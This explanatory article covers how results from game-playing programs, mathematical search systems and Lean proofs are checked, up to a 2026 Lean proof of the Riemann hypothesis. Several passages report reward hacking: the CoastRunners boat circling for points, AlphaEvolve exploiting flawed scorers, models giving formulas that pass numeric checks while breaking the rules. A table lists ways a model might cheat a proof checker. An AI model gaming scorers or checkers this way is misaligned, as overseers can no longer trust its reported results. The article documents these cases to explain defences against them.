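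KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of its training games from ring positions. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested that defence and two others. In one, they alternated nine rounds of training between an attacker and a defender. In the other, they replaced KataGo's type of network with a vision transformer, in case the old design was the cause. They then trained new attackers against each defended program, which searched 65,536 positions per move in these tests:

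| Defence | Won by the new attacker |
|---|---|
| Training on ring positions (KataGo, May 2024) | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 78% |

All three attackers used variations on the ring. People find these about equally easy to counter, but a program that had learned to stop one often failed against the next. Another attacker found a different trick, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason, and won 91% of its games when KataGo searched 512 positions per move.

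The defences made attacks harder. An attacker trained from an early starting point against the nine-round defender won 81% of games at 512 positions per move but only 4% at 4,096. Defending against a known, fixed attack also took little computing power. Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might work, but in their nine rounds, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing power as learning to stop them. A team that relies on a program trained by self-play should therefore search separately for ways to beat it, because the program's record against itself doesn't show whether other opponents can.

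### A score that is not the goal

Most people would say the goal of CoastRunners, a boat-racing computer game, is to finish quickly and ahead of the other boats. But the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and none directly for progress around the course. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that learned from those points. It found a lagoon where it could turn in circles and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, hit other boats, went the wrong way and never needed to finish the race, it scored 20% higher on average than human players.

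The game counted the points correctly, but the researchers had assumed that a high score would mean a good race, and on this course it did not. This is an early and simple case of reward hacking, which a person could have spotted by watching one race. OpenAI suggested that even a very small amount of human feedback might have prevented it.

Designers are tempted to award points along the way because they make learning easier. DeepMind (2020) describes the boat's points as this kind of help, which can change what the best strategy is. An agent rewarded only for finishing may go a long time without any success to learn from, like the language model in the first section that failed all eight attempts at a question. Self-play in Go avoids this problem because one side wins every game, however badly both play. AlphaGo Zero could therefore learn from the final result alone. After three hours of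 training it was still capturing stones greedily, like a beginner, but captures earned it nothing unless they helped it win. It later stopped playing this way, which it might not have done if each capture had been rewarded.

### ARC-AGI-3 and the choice of test setup

Language models now play games too, and a 2026 dispute concerned a different part of the scoring. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games from the ARC Prize Foundation. A player gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. A program compares the number of actions a model needs with a human baseline.

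ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from September 2026, reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the "Standard" setup and 99.9% in the "Provider Adapter" setup on the same set of games. In both setups, software around the model passes it the state of the game and sends back its moves. The Standard setup is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes that the model saves. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories instead of losing them.

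OpenAI had argued for such a change in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) points out that the official setup threw away the model's reasoning after each action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The setup also dropped the oldest moves once the record grew too long. On the public games, changing both settings raised the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI trains its models to work with the new settings and uses them in its own products.

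ARC Prize argues that the Standard setup compares models from different companies on equal terms, and that a truly general AI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. It now publishes both scores, which seems the right decision. A developer who plans to use Astra with OpenAI's memory features learns more from the 99.9%, while someone comparing it with another company's model under identical conditions needs the 62.7%.

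The choice of setup affected scores more than how hard the model was told to think. With reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter setup, while its scores in the Standard setup ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% across six effort levels. The choice of which effort level to report therefore also mattered a good deal in the Standard setup. People had also decided what to count as human performance. The baseline for each game level is the median number of actions among testers who completed it, which excludes everyone who gave up. OpenAI estimates that the average tester would have scored 48%.

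Readers can easily lose track of these choices once a score circulates. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although only the lower figure came from the Standard setup. Astra's comparable score is 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement. Board games involve similar choices. In AlphaZero's match with Stockfish, each side had one minute per move, and Stockfish ran on 64 processor threads with one gigabyte of memory for storing positions. Teams running such tests should fix these conditions before they see any results and publish them with the score.

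## Mathematical objects that a program can test

Solving some open problems in mathematics means finding an object, such as a large set with no forbidden pattern, a matrix with a certain property or a counterexample to a conjecture. Finding the object can take decades, but a short program can often test it once it is found.

### A cap-set check by hand

The cap-set problem uses points whose coordinates are all 0, 1 or 2. Three different points form a line if, in every coordinate, their values add up to a multiple of 3. A cap set is a set of points that contains no line, and the aim is to make it as large as possible.

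With two coordinates there are nine points. Suppose a search proposes the set (0,0), (0,1), (1,0), (1,1). It contains four triples to check:

| Triple | Sum | Line? |
|---|---|---|
| (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) | (1,1) | No |
| (0,0), (0,1), (1,1) | (1,2) | No |
| (0,0), (1,0), (1,1) | (2,1) | No |
| (0,1), (1,0), (1,1) | (2,2) | No |

The set is valid and scores 4. If the search adds (2,2), the set fails, because (0,0), (1,1) and (2,2) add up to (3,3).

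The same test works on much larger sets. With eight coordinates there are 6,561 points, and the number of ways to choose 500 of them has more than 700 digits. But a set of 500 points has only about 20.7 million triples, which a computer can check in seconds. The test uses whole numbers, so it makes no rounding errors.

A valid set of 500 points proves that a cap set of that size exists, but not that no larger one does. With two coordinates, a program could prove that four points is the maximum by checking that each of the 126 sets of five points contains a line. With eight coordinates, there are far too many sets to check.

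### How FunSearch and AlphaEvolve search

FunSearch, from DeepMind, found cap sets larger than the best known ones. It and its successor AlphaEvolve search for programs that build objects, instead of changing the objects directly:

1. A person writes a scorer and a few simple starting programs.
2. The system shows some of the better programs to a language model, which writes changed versions.
3. Each new program runs and builds an object.
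4. The scorer measures the object and returns a number.
5. The programs with the highest scores become the starting point for the next round.

Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, explain why this helps. Many of the best mathematical objects have a short description as code, while most of the mediocre ones do not, so a search through programs can skip many dead ends. They also compare the two systems:

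| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| Code it changes | One function, up to 10–20 lines | A whole file, up to hundreds of lines |
| Time to score a program | Up to 20 minutes on one processor | Hours, on many processors |
| Programs the model writes | Millions | Thousands |

For most problems, Georgiev and colleagues used AlphaEvolve in a "search mode", where each program is itself a search method. The program gets a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best object so far, and is scored on the best object it finds. One call to the language model can therefore lead to millions of tests that take little compute. In the "generalizer mode", a program has to build good objects for many problem sizes, in the hope that it contains a pattern that works for all of them.

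### Results on 67 problems

Georgiev and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems, some of them already solved. It matched the best known result in most cases and improved on it in several. The table lists three of the improvements and one clear failure.

| Problem | Best known | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| Most equal spheres that can touch a central one in 11 dimensions | 592 | 593 |
| Side of the smallest cube that holds 11 unit cubes | 2.9121 | 2.8945 |
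| Smallest set of whole numbers whose differences include 1 to *n* (size squared, divided by *n*) | 2.6571 | 2.6390 |
| Longest sequence of +1s and −1s in which the sum of every *d*-th term, for any *d*, stays between −2 and 2 | 1,160 | 380 |

Setting up a problem took up to a few hours on average. On one easy problem, a cheap language model beat the published result for a few dollars. But expert help made a large difference. AlphaEvolve improved the third result only after the researchers gave it code for a known family of sets. On the fourth, it reached a length of 200 on its own and 380 after a hint about the structure of good sequences. On another problem, it found a better construction after the researchers told it only that one was possible.

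AlphaEvolve also looked for counterexamples to several conjectures and found none, which is weak evidence that the conjectures are true. In the sequence problem, the search missed a much longer sequence, and no one could have told this from the scores without already knowing the answer. Georgiev and colleagues found that the system works best when the score improves gradually as the object gets better. They think it is probably the wrong tool for problems that need deep new ideas.

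### Scorers that use approximate numbers

Many problems involve distances, areas or functions instead of whole numbers. Their scoring programs often round numbers or test a condition only at selected points, so a search can find objects that score well because of these shortcuts.

The first problem that Georgiev and colleagues tried was to find a function with a certain kind of overlap with shifted copies of itself. The scorer estimated areas under curves from a limited number of values. AlphaEvolve could propose any function, and it always ended up with a highly irregular one that got an impossibly high score. The researchers write that they would now allow only step functions, which are constant on pieces of equal width. A program can calculate the areas under these by adding up rectangles instead of sampling.

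In another case, the task was to find how few triangles a network can have for a given number of connections. AlphaEvolve proposed 100 networks, and the scorer plotted each as a point, joined the points with straight lines and measured the area underneath, with a smaller area scoring better. But parts of the true curve bulge upwards, so a straight line between two points on it can pass below the curve, through values that no network can reach. AlphaEvolve placed its points to make the measured area as small as possible by exploiting this flaw. The researchers noticed because the score was better than the proven optimum. They replaced the straight lines with a limit on how fast the true curve can rise, and the search then found the right answer.

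Exact arithmetic solves only part of this problem, because a scorer can still miss errors between the points it tests. Suppose a function must never be negative between 0 and 1, and the scorer tests it at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on. The function (x − 0.55)² − 0.002 passes, since its lowest value at those points is 0.0005, but at 0.55 it is −0.002. The scorer also has to cover the gaps, for example by calculating the function's true minimum.

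Rounding causes a different error. In ordinary computer arithmetic, 0.1 + 0.2 comes out as 0.30000000000000004, so a program that tests whether a point lies exactly on a line may reject a point that does. If the program allows a small tolerance, it will also accept points that are merely close to the line. In a problem about points and lines, Georgiev and colleagues avoided this by allowing only points with whole-number coordinates and lines whose slopes and intercepts are fractions. The test is then exact, but the search can't find arrangements that need other numbers.

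Researchers using AlphaEvolve on some problems related to sphere packing wrote a fast scorer that rounds numbers, which they call "leaky", and a slower one that uses exact fractions. They do not report that AlphaEvolve exploited the fast one. A team with both scorers could use the fast one during the search and check the winners with the exact one. This stops false results from being reported, but if the search has spent days exploiting the fast scorer's errors, every winner may fail the exact check.

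Mathematicians can sometimes turn an approximate object into an exact one. In the problem of spheres touching a central one, the researchers accepted a total overlap below about 10⁻²⁰ and then used a proof that an exact arrangement exists nearby. Another way to get an exact result is to describe each outer sphere by a whole-number vector pointing towards it from the centre. Two spheres don't overlap if the distance between their vectors is at least the length of the longer vector, because the angle between them is then at least 60 degrees. For (3, 0) and (1, 3), the squared lengths are 9 and 10 and the squared distance is 13, so they pass without any rounding.

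Without such a step, the result remains a candidate. AlphaEvolve took two hours to find an arrangement of seven equal cylinders that all touch one another to within a total error of about 10⁻²³. Other mathematicians had already used months of computing time to prove that such arrangements exist. For some new arrangements of points on a sphere, Georgiev and colleagues accepted errors below 10⁻⁸ and left the proof to future work.

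### The Jacobian counterexample and the Hadamard matrices

*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) describes two results from the summer of 2026 that were easier to confirm because their tests are exact.

The *Jacobian conjecture* is about polynomial maps, which turn one point into another using only addition and multiplication. One example sends (x, y) to (x + y², y). The Jacobian determinant of a map measures how much it stretches or shrinks space near each point. In the example, the determinant is 1 everywhere, and another polynomial map, which sends (x, y) to (x − y², y), reverses the first. According to the conjecture, every polynomial map whose Jacobian determinant is a nonzero constant can be reversed by another polynomial map.

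In July, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a three-dimensional counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, found with the model Claude Fable 5. The map's Jacobian determinant is a nonzero constant, but the map sends two different points to the same point, so it has no inverse. Checking this means expanding one determinant and evaluating the map at two points. Within a day, others had verified the counterexample in Isabelle, a proof assistant that checks every logical step. It also disproves the conjecture in every higher dimension, since the map can be extended to leave the extra coordinates unchanged.

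A *Hadamard matrix* is a square grid of +1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their positions. This one has order 4, meaning four rows and four columns:

| | | | |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |

Mathematicians conjecture that such a matrix exists for every order that is a multiple of 4. After someone constructed one of order 428 in 2005, the smallest unknown case was 668. On 12 August, Alpöge and two colleagues, assisted by Claude, announced matrices for all twelve unknown orders below 2,000, including 668. To test the matrix of order 668, a program compares 222,778 pairs of rows, or about 149 million pairs of entries, which takes very little time. There are 2 to the power 446,224 possible grids of that size.

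As in Go, *f* is zero if the code is right, so it doesn't matter how many failed attempts came before, or whether a person or a model had the decisive idea. But someone still has to check that the program tests the right property.

### When a numerical match is not a proof

*Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (Wang, Motwani and colleagues, 2026) presents HorizonMath, a set of 113 mostly unsolved problems with automatic checkers. Most require a formula for a number that mathematicians can so far only approximate. Others require an object that beats a published record, or one that nobody has found. The checker accepts a formula if it agrees with the known value to 20 digits, or fewer if fewer are known. The model gets at most five of those digits, so that it can't adjust a formula until it fits.

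A wrong formula can match the remaining digits by luck, though this is very unlikely. For example, the number *e* to the power π√163 differs from the whole number 262,537,412,640,768,744 by less than a trillionth, so the two are identical when rounded to 20 significant digits. Wang and colleagues therefore describe formulas that pass the test as "strong conjectures until proven".

A more common problem was that answers had the right value but were not the kind of formula the question asked for. A program can match all 20 digits by running the same approximate calculation that produced the known value, which adds no new knowledge. HorizonMath forbids this and uses a language model to check for it. GPT-5.4 Pro produced 43 answers that passed the numerical test but broke the rules, and 8 valid solutions. GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest setting produced 16 such answers and 13 valid solutions, the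 best score of any model, though seven of the 13 were for problems with known answers. The language model that enforces the rules can also make mistakes, either accepting answers that break them or rejecting valid ones.

In total, the models produced six new results on the benchmark, and experts checked each one. One was a formula for an integral from physics, and it matched the integral's known value to 140 digits. Wang and colleagues also derive the formula, which supports it in a way that more matching digits could not.

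*FrontierMath: Open Problems*, from the research organisation Epoch AI, has 50 problems from working mathematicians, each with its own checker. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) report in *FrontierMath Erdős* that these checkers take a lot of work to write and are prone to errors. In July 2026, Epoch removed two problems because their checkers could not recognise correct solutions reliably enough. The main danger in this case was that a model could have solved a famous problem without anyone noticing, because the checker rejected its correct solution.

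Epoch also estimates that 10–40% of the problems, or 5 to 20 of them, have no solution of the kind the checker tests for. On those problems *p* is zero, so anything that passes is a false pass. If the checker is exact, nothing will pass, and no length of search will show whether the object does not exist or is just hard to find.

The largest limit is that most open problems require a proof that something holds in every case, which no list of examples can provide. For this reason, Adamczewski and Bloom's own benchmark requires formal proofs rather than objects, which also lets a model disprove a conjecture.

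### What people still review

People rarely need to read the failed candidates in these searches, and each problem usually has only a few successful ones. They mostly review the scorer and what the result means.

One good way to test the scorer is to run the search on a problem with a known optimum, as in the triangle example. If a result scores better than the optimum, the scorer is wrong. An open problem has no known optimum to compare against, so a surprisingly large improvement calls for a second test with separate code. In one geometry problem, Georgiev and colleagues calculated areas with standard software and then checked them by sampling many points.

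The search can also reveal a mistake in the question. The researchers thought they knew exactly which values satisfied an inequality about polynomials and asked AlphaEvolve to confirm this, but its results suggested a larger range. They had overlooked the effect of one of their own conditions. As a result, they proposed two new inequalities, which another mathematician later proved.

A program can test a construction at many sizes but not at every size, so these tests can't confirm claims that go beyond the tested cases. When AlphaEvolve found sets with unusually few sums and products, the researchers concluded that the advantage came from the relatively small sizes they had tested and would not matter at very large ones. For another problem, AlphaEvolve found a general construction in three dimensions. A second AI system derived a formula for its size, and AlphaProof turned the argument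 into a formal proof. In four and five dimensions, the arguments were too difficult for AlphaProof, so the researchers checked them by hand.

**Novelty.** A checker can compare a result with the record it was given, but that record may be out of date. Even a real improvement may be close to earlier work. AlphaEvolve's four-dimensional construction matched a published one except in a small part of the space, although the researchers had not given AlphaEvolve that paper. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) found that only 38% of 24 automated research systems described any method for checking novelty.

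Neither the size of an improvement nor the fame of a problem reliably shows how much a result matters. On one problem about random quantities, AlphaEvolve improved a known bound only in the eighth decimal place. But when the researchers ran it on hundreds of related cases, the results looked like bell curves, which helped Terence Tao, one of the four, prove a general theorem. The Jacobian conjecture is famous, but according to Liu, experts care mostly about the two-dimensional case, which the counterexample leaves open.

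## Formal proofs checked by computer

When a problem calls for a general proof instead of an object, mathematicians usually write the proof in ordinary language and leave out steps that an expert can fill in. In a *formal proof*, the author writes every step in a language strict enough for a program to check. A search can then try thousands of proofs and discard the faulty ones without anyone reading them.

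The systems in this section use Lean, which its creator, Leonardo de Moura (2025), describes as both a programming language and a proof assistant. Lean's users share Mathlib, a large library of definitions and proved theorems that new proofs can build on.

### A two-line theorem

This theorem states that doubling a whole number always gives an even number:

```
theorem double_is_even (n : ℕ) : ∃ k, n + n = 2 * k :=
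  ⟨n, by omega⟩
```

The first line is the statement that for every natural number *n* (0, 1, 2 and so on), there is a *k* such that *n* + *n* = 2*k*. The second line is the proof. It uses *n* as the value of *k*, then calls `omega`, a program for routine arithmetic, to show that *n* + *n* = 2*n*. If the second line used *n* + 1 instead, Lean would report an error.

Programs like `omega`, called *tactics*, can be long and may have bugs, so Lean requires each one to produce a detailed proof. A small program called the *kernel* then checks each step against the rules of logic.

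Every proof also rests on *axioms*, statements that Lean accepts without proof. Lean has three standard ones. `propext` makes two statements equal if each implies the other. `Quot.sound` lets mathematicians treat related objects as one, as when 1/2 and 2/4 become the same fraction. `Classical.choice` picks an element from any nonempty collection. An author who hasn't finished a proof can write `sorry` in the gap. This adds a fourth axiom, which anyone can find by having Lean list the axioms a theorem uses.

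### How AlphaProof learns from the kernel

De Moura compares proving a theorem in Lean to playing a game, and DeepMind's AlphaProof learns to prove theorems in much the same way as AlphaZero learned chess:

1. The position is the list of statements that remain to be proved. In the example, it starts with the whole theorem.
2. A move is one step of a proof. A neural network suggests moves, and a search explores where they lead. Choosing *n* for *k* leaves only *n* + *n* = 2*n* to prove.
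3. Lean carries out the move and returns the new list, or an error if the rules don't allow the step.
4. When the list is empty and the kernel accepts the proof, AlphaProof has won. Training then makes the moves that led to the win more likely.

The reward therefore depends on whether the kernel accepts the proof, as AlphaZero's depended on the result of the game. Self-play gives a program wins to learn from, but a theorem that is too hard gives it none, so AlphaProof needs many problems of varied difficulty. Some of the training statements can be mistranslations of the original problems. A valid proof of the wrong statement is still an example of valid reasoning, so it does little harm in training, although it would be useless as an answer to the original question.

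At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students, AlphaProof and a second DeepMind system for geometry together performed at silver-medal level. People translated the problems by hand into Lean for AlphaProof.

### Two separate questions

Barring bugs, the kernel correctly determines whether a proof establishes a formal statement, but it cannot determine whether the statement means what people intended.

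Lean defines 3 − 5 as 0 for natural numbers, because there are no negative natural numbers. It therefore accepts a proof that 3 − 5 = 0. The proof is valid, but a person who expected ordinary subtraction would misread the theorem.

People have to compare the formal statement with the original question, but only once for each problem, however many proofs the search tries. The statement is usually much shorter than the proof, although it may depend on definitions elsewhere that also need checking.

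### What Comparator rules out

The Lean community's *Did you prove it?*, a guide for people who think they have proved something in Lean, recommends putting the code in a complete project that records the versions of Lean and Mathlib, so that others can compile it. If the author is honest, a successful compilation and a list of axioms are good evidence that the proof is correct. But a model that is rewarded for every accepted proof might find ways to get an invalid one accepted.

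Comparator, developed by the Lean FRO, the organisation that develops Lean, is designed to check proofs from authors who may try to cheat. Adamczewski and Bloom use it in their benchmark, FrontierMath Erdős. The model and Comparator run in separate isolated containers without network access.

| What a model might try | What prevents it |
|---|---|
| Change its copy of Lean, Mathlib or the problem | Only the source code of the proof leaves the model's container |
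| Hide code that runs while Lean compiles the proof | Compilation happens in a sandbox with little write access, and Comparator reaches its verdict outside it |
| Prove a similar but easier theorem | The theorem has to be identical to a trusted copy |
| Redefine a word in the theorem | Every definition that the theorem depends on has to be identical too |
| Assume the answer as an axiom, or leave a gap | Comparator allows only the three standard axioms |
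| Avoid the kernel, for example by switching off its check | Comparator runs the whole proof through the kernel again |

A submission can make a statement easy to prove by redefining a word in it. For example, Goldbach's conjecture states that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If a submission redefined "prime" to include every whole number, the proof would take one line.

The axiom check also rejects proofs that use `native_decide`, which proves a claim by running a compiled program. These proofs depend on the whole Lean compiler being correct, and there are known ways to make `native_decide` accept false claims.

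A user still has to trust the kernel, Comparator and the sandbox. The user also has to trust the original copy of the statement, since Comparator only checks that the submission matches it.

### FrontierMath Erdős

Thomas Bloom runs a website that collects problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. For the benchmark, he chose the most interesting and difficult of the 652 that were still open. His selection became 68 conjectures in Lean for a model to prove or disprove. One of the problems is to find the fewest colours needed to colour every point of the plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart match. The answer is known to be 5, 6 or 7, so each value became a separate conjecture.

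Five AI systems tried each of the 68 conjectures once, with limits of $300 and 72 hours per attempt. GPT-6 Astra solved two (3%), and the other four systems solved none. Astra's total budget was $20,400, or about $10,000 per success. The difference between the systems may be luck, because by the rule for audits given earlier, a system with no successes in 68 attempts could still have a success rate of up to about 4%.

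Low scores could also reflect difficulty with Lean rather than with mathematics. A model may find a correct argument that uses a well-known theorem missing from Mathlib. It then has to prove that theorem in Lean, which may take more work than the argument itself.

The systems made 340 attempts in total, and only two passed. Most of the human review happened before the attempts began. Fifty of the Lean statements came from an existing collection. Where the collection had several versions of a problem, Bloom chose the one that best represented it. An AI pipeline wrote the other 18 statements, and Bloom compared each of those with the original problem.

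### When the statement is wrong

Formal Conjectures is an existing collection of mathematical statements written in Lean and maintained by DeepMind researchers. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) reports that it contains 7,559 statements, 1,642 of them open conjectures. Contributors have found and corrected 291 statements that did not match the intended mathematics. Most of these errors were made in translating a clear original into Lean. In other cases, the original left out a condition that experts take for granted, or was itself wrong.

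The 291 corrections equal about 4% of the collection's current size, but nobody knows how many errors remain. Even a few can account for a large share of a search's results, because a faulty statement is often much easier to settle than the real conjecture. Suppose 4 out of 100 statements are faulty, and a search settles three of them but only about two of the other 96. Three of its five valid proofs will then be for faulty statements. In practice, AlphaProof regularly tries to prove and disprove the statements in Formal Conjectures, and when people inspect its successes, they mostly find faulty statements.

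A surprisingly easy proof is a good reason to reread the statement. The maintainers require review by people who know both Lean and the relevant mathematics, and they add small test theorems for new definitions. If someone can disprove a simple case that mathematicians know to be true, a definition must be wrong.

**Erdős problem 728** was already too vague before anyone translated it. It concerns factorials, such as 4! = 1 × 2 × 3 × 4. The problem is to find how large the gap *a* + *b* − *n* can be when *a*! × *b*! divides *n*! × (*a* + *b* − *n*)!. For example, with *a* = 6, *b* = 5 and *n* = 10, the gap is 1, and 86,400 goes into 3,628,800 exactly 42 times.

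But anyone can make the gap as large as they like by setting *b* equal to *n*. The gap then equals *a*, and both products are *a*! × *n*!. For example, if *n* and *b* are 10 and *a* is 1,000, the gap is 1,000. An AI system could have submitted this as a valid but worthless answer. To exclude such cases, people added the condition that *a* and *b* both stay below a fixed share of *n*, such as 90%.

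GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle, a proof system from the company Harmonic, then solved this version with a Lean proof that the gap can be close to any chosen multiple of the logarithm of *n* for infinitely many *n*. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (Sothanaphan, 2026) calls it the first Erdős problem that people regard as fully solved by AI without human help. People had still helped decide what would count as a solution.

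**Nine proofs, four solved problems.** Tsoukalas and colleagues (2026) ran a DeepMind system on all 353 statements of Erdős problems that were then in Formal Conjectures. It settled nine of them. Adamczewski and Bloom looked at what those nine proofs meant for the original problems:

| Erdős problem | What the proofs settled |
|---|---|
| 26, 125, 152 and 846 | The whole problem |
| 741 | Two of three possible meanings of "density" in one part |
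| 12 | Two of three parts |
| 138 | Only a variant of the problem |

All nine proofs passed the formal check, but only four problems were solved beyond doubt. On problem 741, the system disproved the claim for one meaning of "density" and proved it for another, but the claim remains open for the third. A press release could accurately report nine, seven or four successes, so readers need to know whether it counts statements or problems.

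### OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for solving each of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, one of which is about these equations. Solving it requires a proof of any one of four statements, labeled A to D in the institute's official description. Under A and B, a smooth flow with no outside force stays smooth forever. Under C and D, smoothness can break down for some starting flow and some smooth outside force.

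In September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof of C and D. The Lean version used the statement already in Formal Conjectures, with only technical changes, so OpenAI had not substituted an easier problem. The result satisfies the official wording but leaves open whether a fluid can break down with no force acting on it. A mathematician who considers this the real question could accept the proof and still think the main problem is unsolved.

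There was also a dispute over credit, which a proof checker can't settle. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster posted papers on related equations on the day of OpenAI's announcement. Buckmaster alleged that an OpenAI researcher had pressed him to drop Alpöge as a co-author because Alpöge worked at Anthropic. The researcher called the allegations "false and inflammatory".

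As of December, people had not confirmed OpenAI's result as confidently as the next result, according to UA.News' *Clay Institute has not decided on $1m Riemann hypothesis prize*, which cites the BBC.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, another Millennium Prize Problem, dates from 1859. It concerns the zeta function, which mathematicians get by extending the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … to complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The hypothesis is that all the other zeros have a real part of exactly 1/2. If the hypothesis is true, the prime numbers are spread roughly as evenly as they can be.

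On 20 November 2026, Alpöge, who had announced the Jacobian counterexample in July, released a proof he had made with Claude. It consisted of about 17 million lines of Lean and a four-page note. He had started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler area of mathematics. One of Stepanov's techniques doesn't work for whole numbers, so Alpöge replaced it with a chain of transformations. Claude worked out how long the chain had to be.

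At ten seconds a line, reading 17 million lines would take about 24 years of full-time work. The part that people had to compare with the original problem was Mathlib's definition of the hypothesis, which fits on one line:

| Lean | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `∀ (s : ℂ)` | For every complex number *s* |
| `riemannZeta s = 0` | at which the zeta function is zero, |
| `¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)` | other than −2, −4, −6 and so on, |
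| `s ≠ 1` | and other than 1, |
| `s.re = 1 / 2` | the real part of *s* is 1/2. |

The condition about 1 is there because the zeta function is undefined at that point, but a function in Lean must return a value for every input.

One wrong symbol could have made this definition trivial. If the third row allowed *n* to be any complex number (ℂ) instead of a natural number (ℕ), every *s* could be written as −2(*n* + 1) for some *n*, so the condition would exclude every zero. The theorem would be true only because it applied to no zeros, and a model could prove it in a few lines.

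The definition also depends on how Mathlib defines `riemannZeta`. In *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, Loeffler and Stoll (2025) describe building this part of the library, including the formal statement of the hypothesis. They also proved an established theorem about prime numbers as part of the project, which is some evidence that the definitions work as intended. Their paper came out 16 months before Alpöge's proof, so nobody had written the statement to fit the proof.

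### Checking 17 million lines in a day

Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, began publishing a log of his checks on the day of the release. In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), he reports these results from the first day:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Compile all 175,187 files | No errors |
| List the axioms behind the five main theorems | Only the standard three |
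| Compare the Mathlib files with the official ones | All 8,322 identical |
| Run each file through Lean's kernel | All accepted |
| nanoda, a separate kernel written in Rust | Accepted the full proof in 28 minutes on 80 threads |
| con-leche, another separate kernel | Accepted the full proof in about 3 minutes on 64 threads |
| lean4lean, another checker | Accepted all files |

The five theorems include a version of the hypothesis for a wider family, the Dirichlet L-functions. Many published results assume this version.

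None of the checkers found a faulty step, but not every check passed at the first attempt. Five files hit lean4lean's default time limit and passed when Sutherland raised it. Older copies of con-leche and a related checker, con-ron, returned no verdict because they didn't support one feature of the proof.

Sutherland used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to run the checks. He also published the files, the commands and digital fingerprints of the data, so readers who worry that Claude was checking its own work can repeat the con-leche check themselves. It takes under four minutes and needs about 50 GB of memory.

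*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a joint statement by the Lean and Mathlib communities on 21 November, declared "full confidence" in the proof. Dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same exported file. Two independent tools, Comparator and con-leche, had confirmed that the theorem in the file exactly matched Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis. Several checkers had then accepted the file, which cannot run hidden code because it contains only data.

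The joint statement lists Lean's official kernel among the checkers that had accepted the export. According to *Гипотеза Римана* (2026), a Russian news report, Sutherland's own run of that check was still running on 22 November, though someone else may have finished it first. Either way, the same kernel had already accepted every file separately, and other checkers had accepted the whole export.

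### Whether the checkers themselves can be wrong

In *Riemann con leche* (2026), Joachim Breitner, who wrote con-leche, explains why people wanted so many checkers. For years, very few serious bugs had turned up in Lean's kernel, but in 2026 AI models became good at finding them, and a short run of discoveries followed in Lean and other proof assistants. Some people worried that an AI agent might use such a bug to get a false proof accepted. Breitner has not yet seen an agent try this without being asked.

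A bug in one checker is less likely to appear in another written by different people in a different language. Running several checkers helps less if the flaw is in Lean's logic, which they all follow. Con-leche and con-ron address this problem too, because each comes with a formal proof that it can never accept a proof of a false statement, as long as standard set theory is sound.

Even then, a fault in the computer or in the compiler that turns con-leche into a running program could lead to a wrong verdict. For the Riemann hypothesis, such a fault would have to make several different programs give the same wrong verdict, which is very unlikely.

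### What the Clay Institute requires

The proof did not immediately earn the $1 million prize. On 22 November, the institute's website still listed the hypothesis as unsolved, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). The rules require that a solution appear in a qualifying publication, that at least two years pass, and that mathematicians generally accept it. Unless the rules change, a prize could hardly come before the end of 2028.

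In its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* of 4 December 2026, the Clay Mathematics Institute called the announcement a moment of "enormous historic significance". It acknowledged that the rules were written when formal verification was much less developed, but stood by their principles, which concern both correctness and "the broad acceptance that flows from understanding". Its president, Martin Bridson, told the BBC that the institute had not decided whether to award Alpöge the prize.

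Alpöge agrees that the understanding is incomplete. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes him as presenting the argument "before having mastered a massive neighbourhood around its mathematics". He also warned that his description of the parts Claude worked out "might make zero sense", and referred readers to the Lean code. He later apologised for joking that a written version would run to 250,000 pages, a figure some newspapers reported.

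### The cost of formalisation

Checking a formal proof takes little effort, but writing one by hand is slow. Floris van Doorn, a mathematician at the University of Bonn, estimates in Spektrum's *Beweisprüfer und KI* that formalising one page of a textbook proof takes several days or even weeks, assuming all the necessary definitions already exist. At one week a page, a 30-page paper would take more than half a year.

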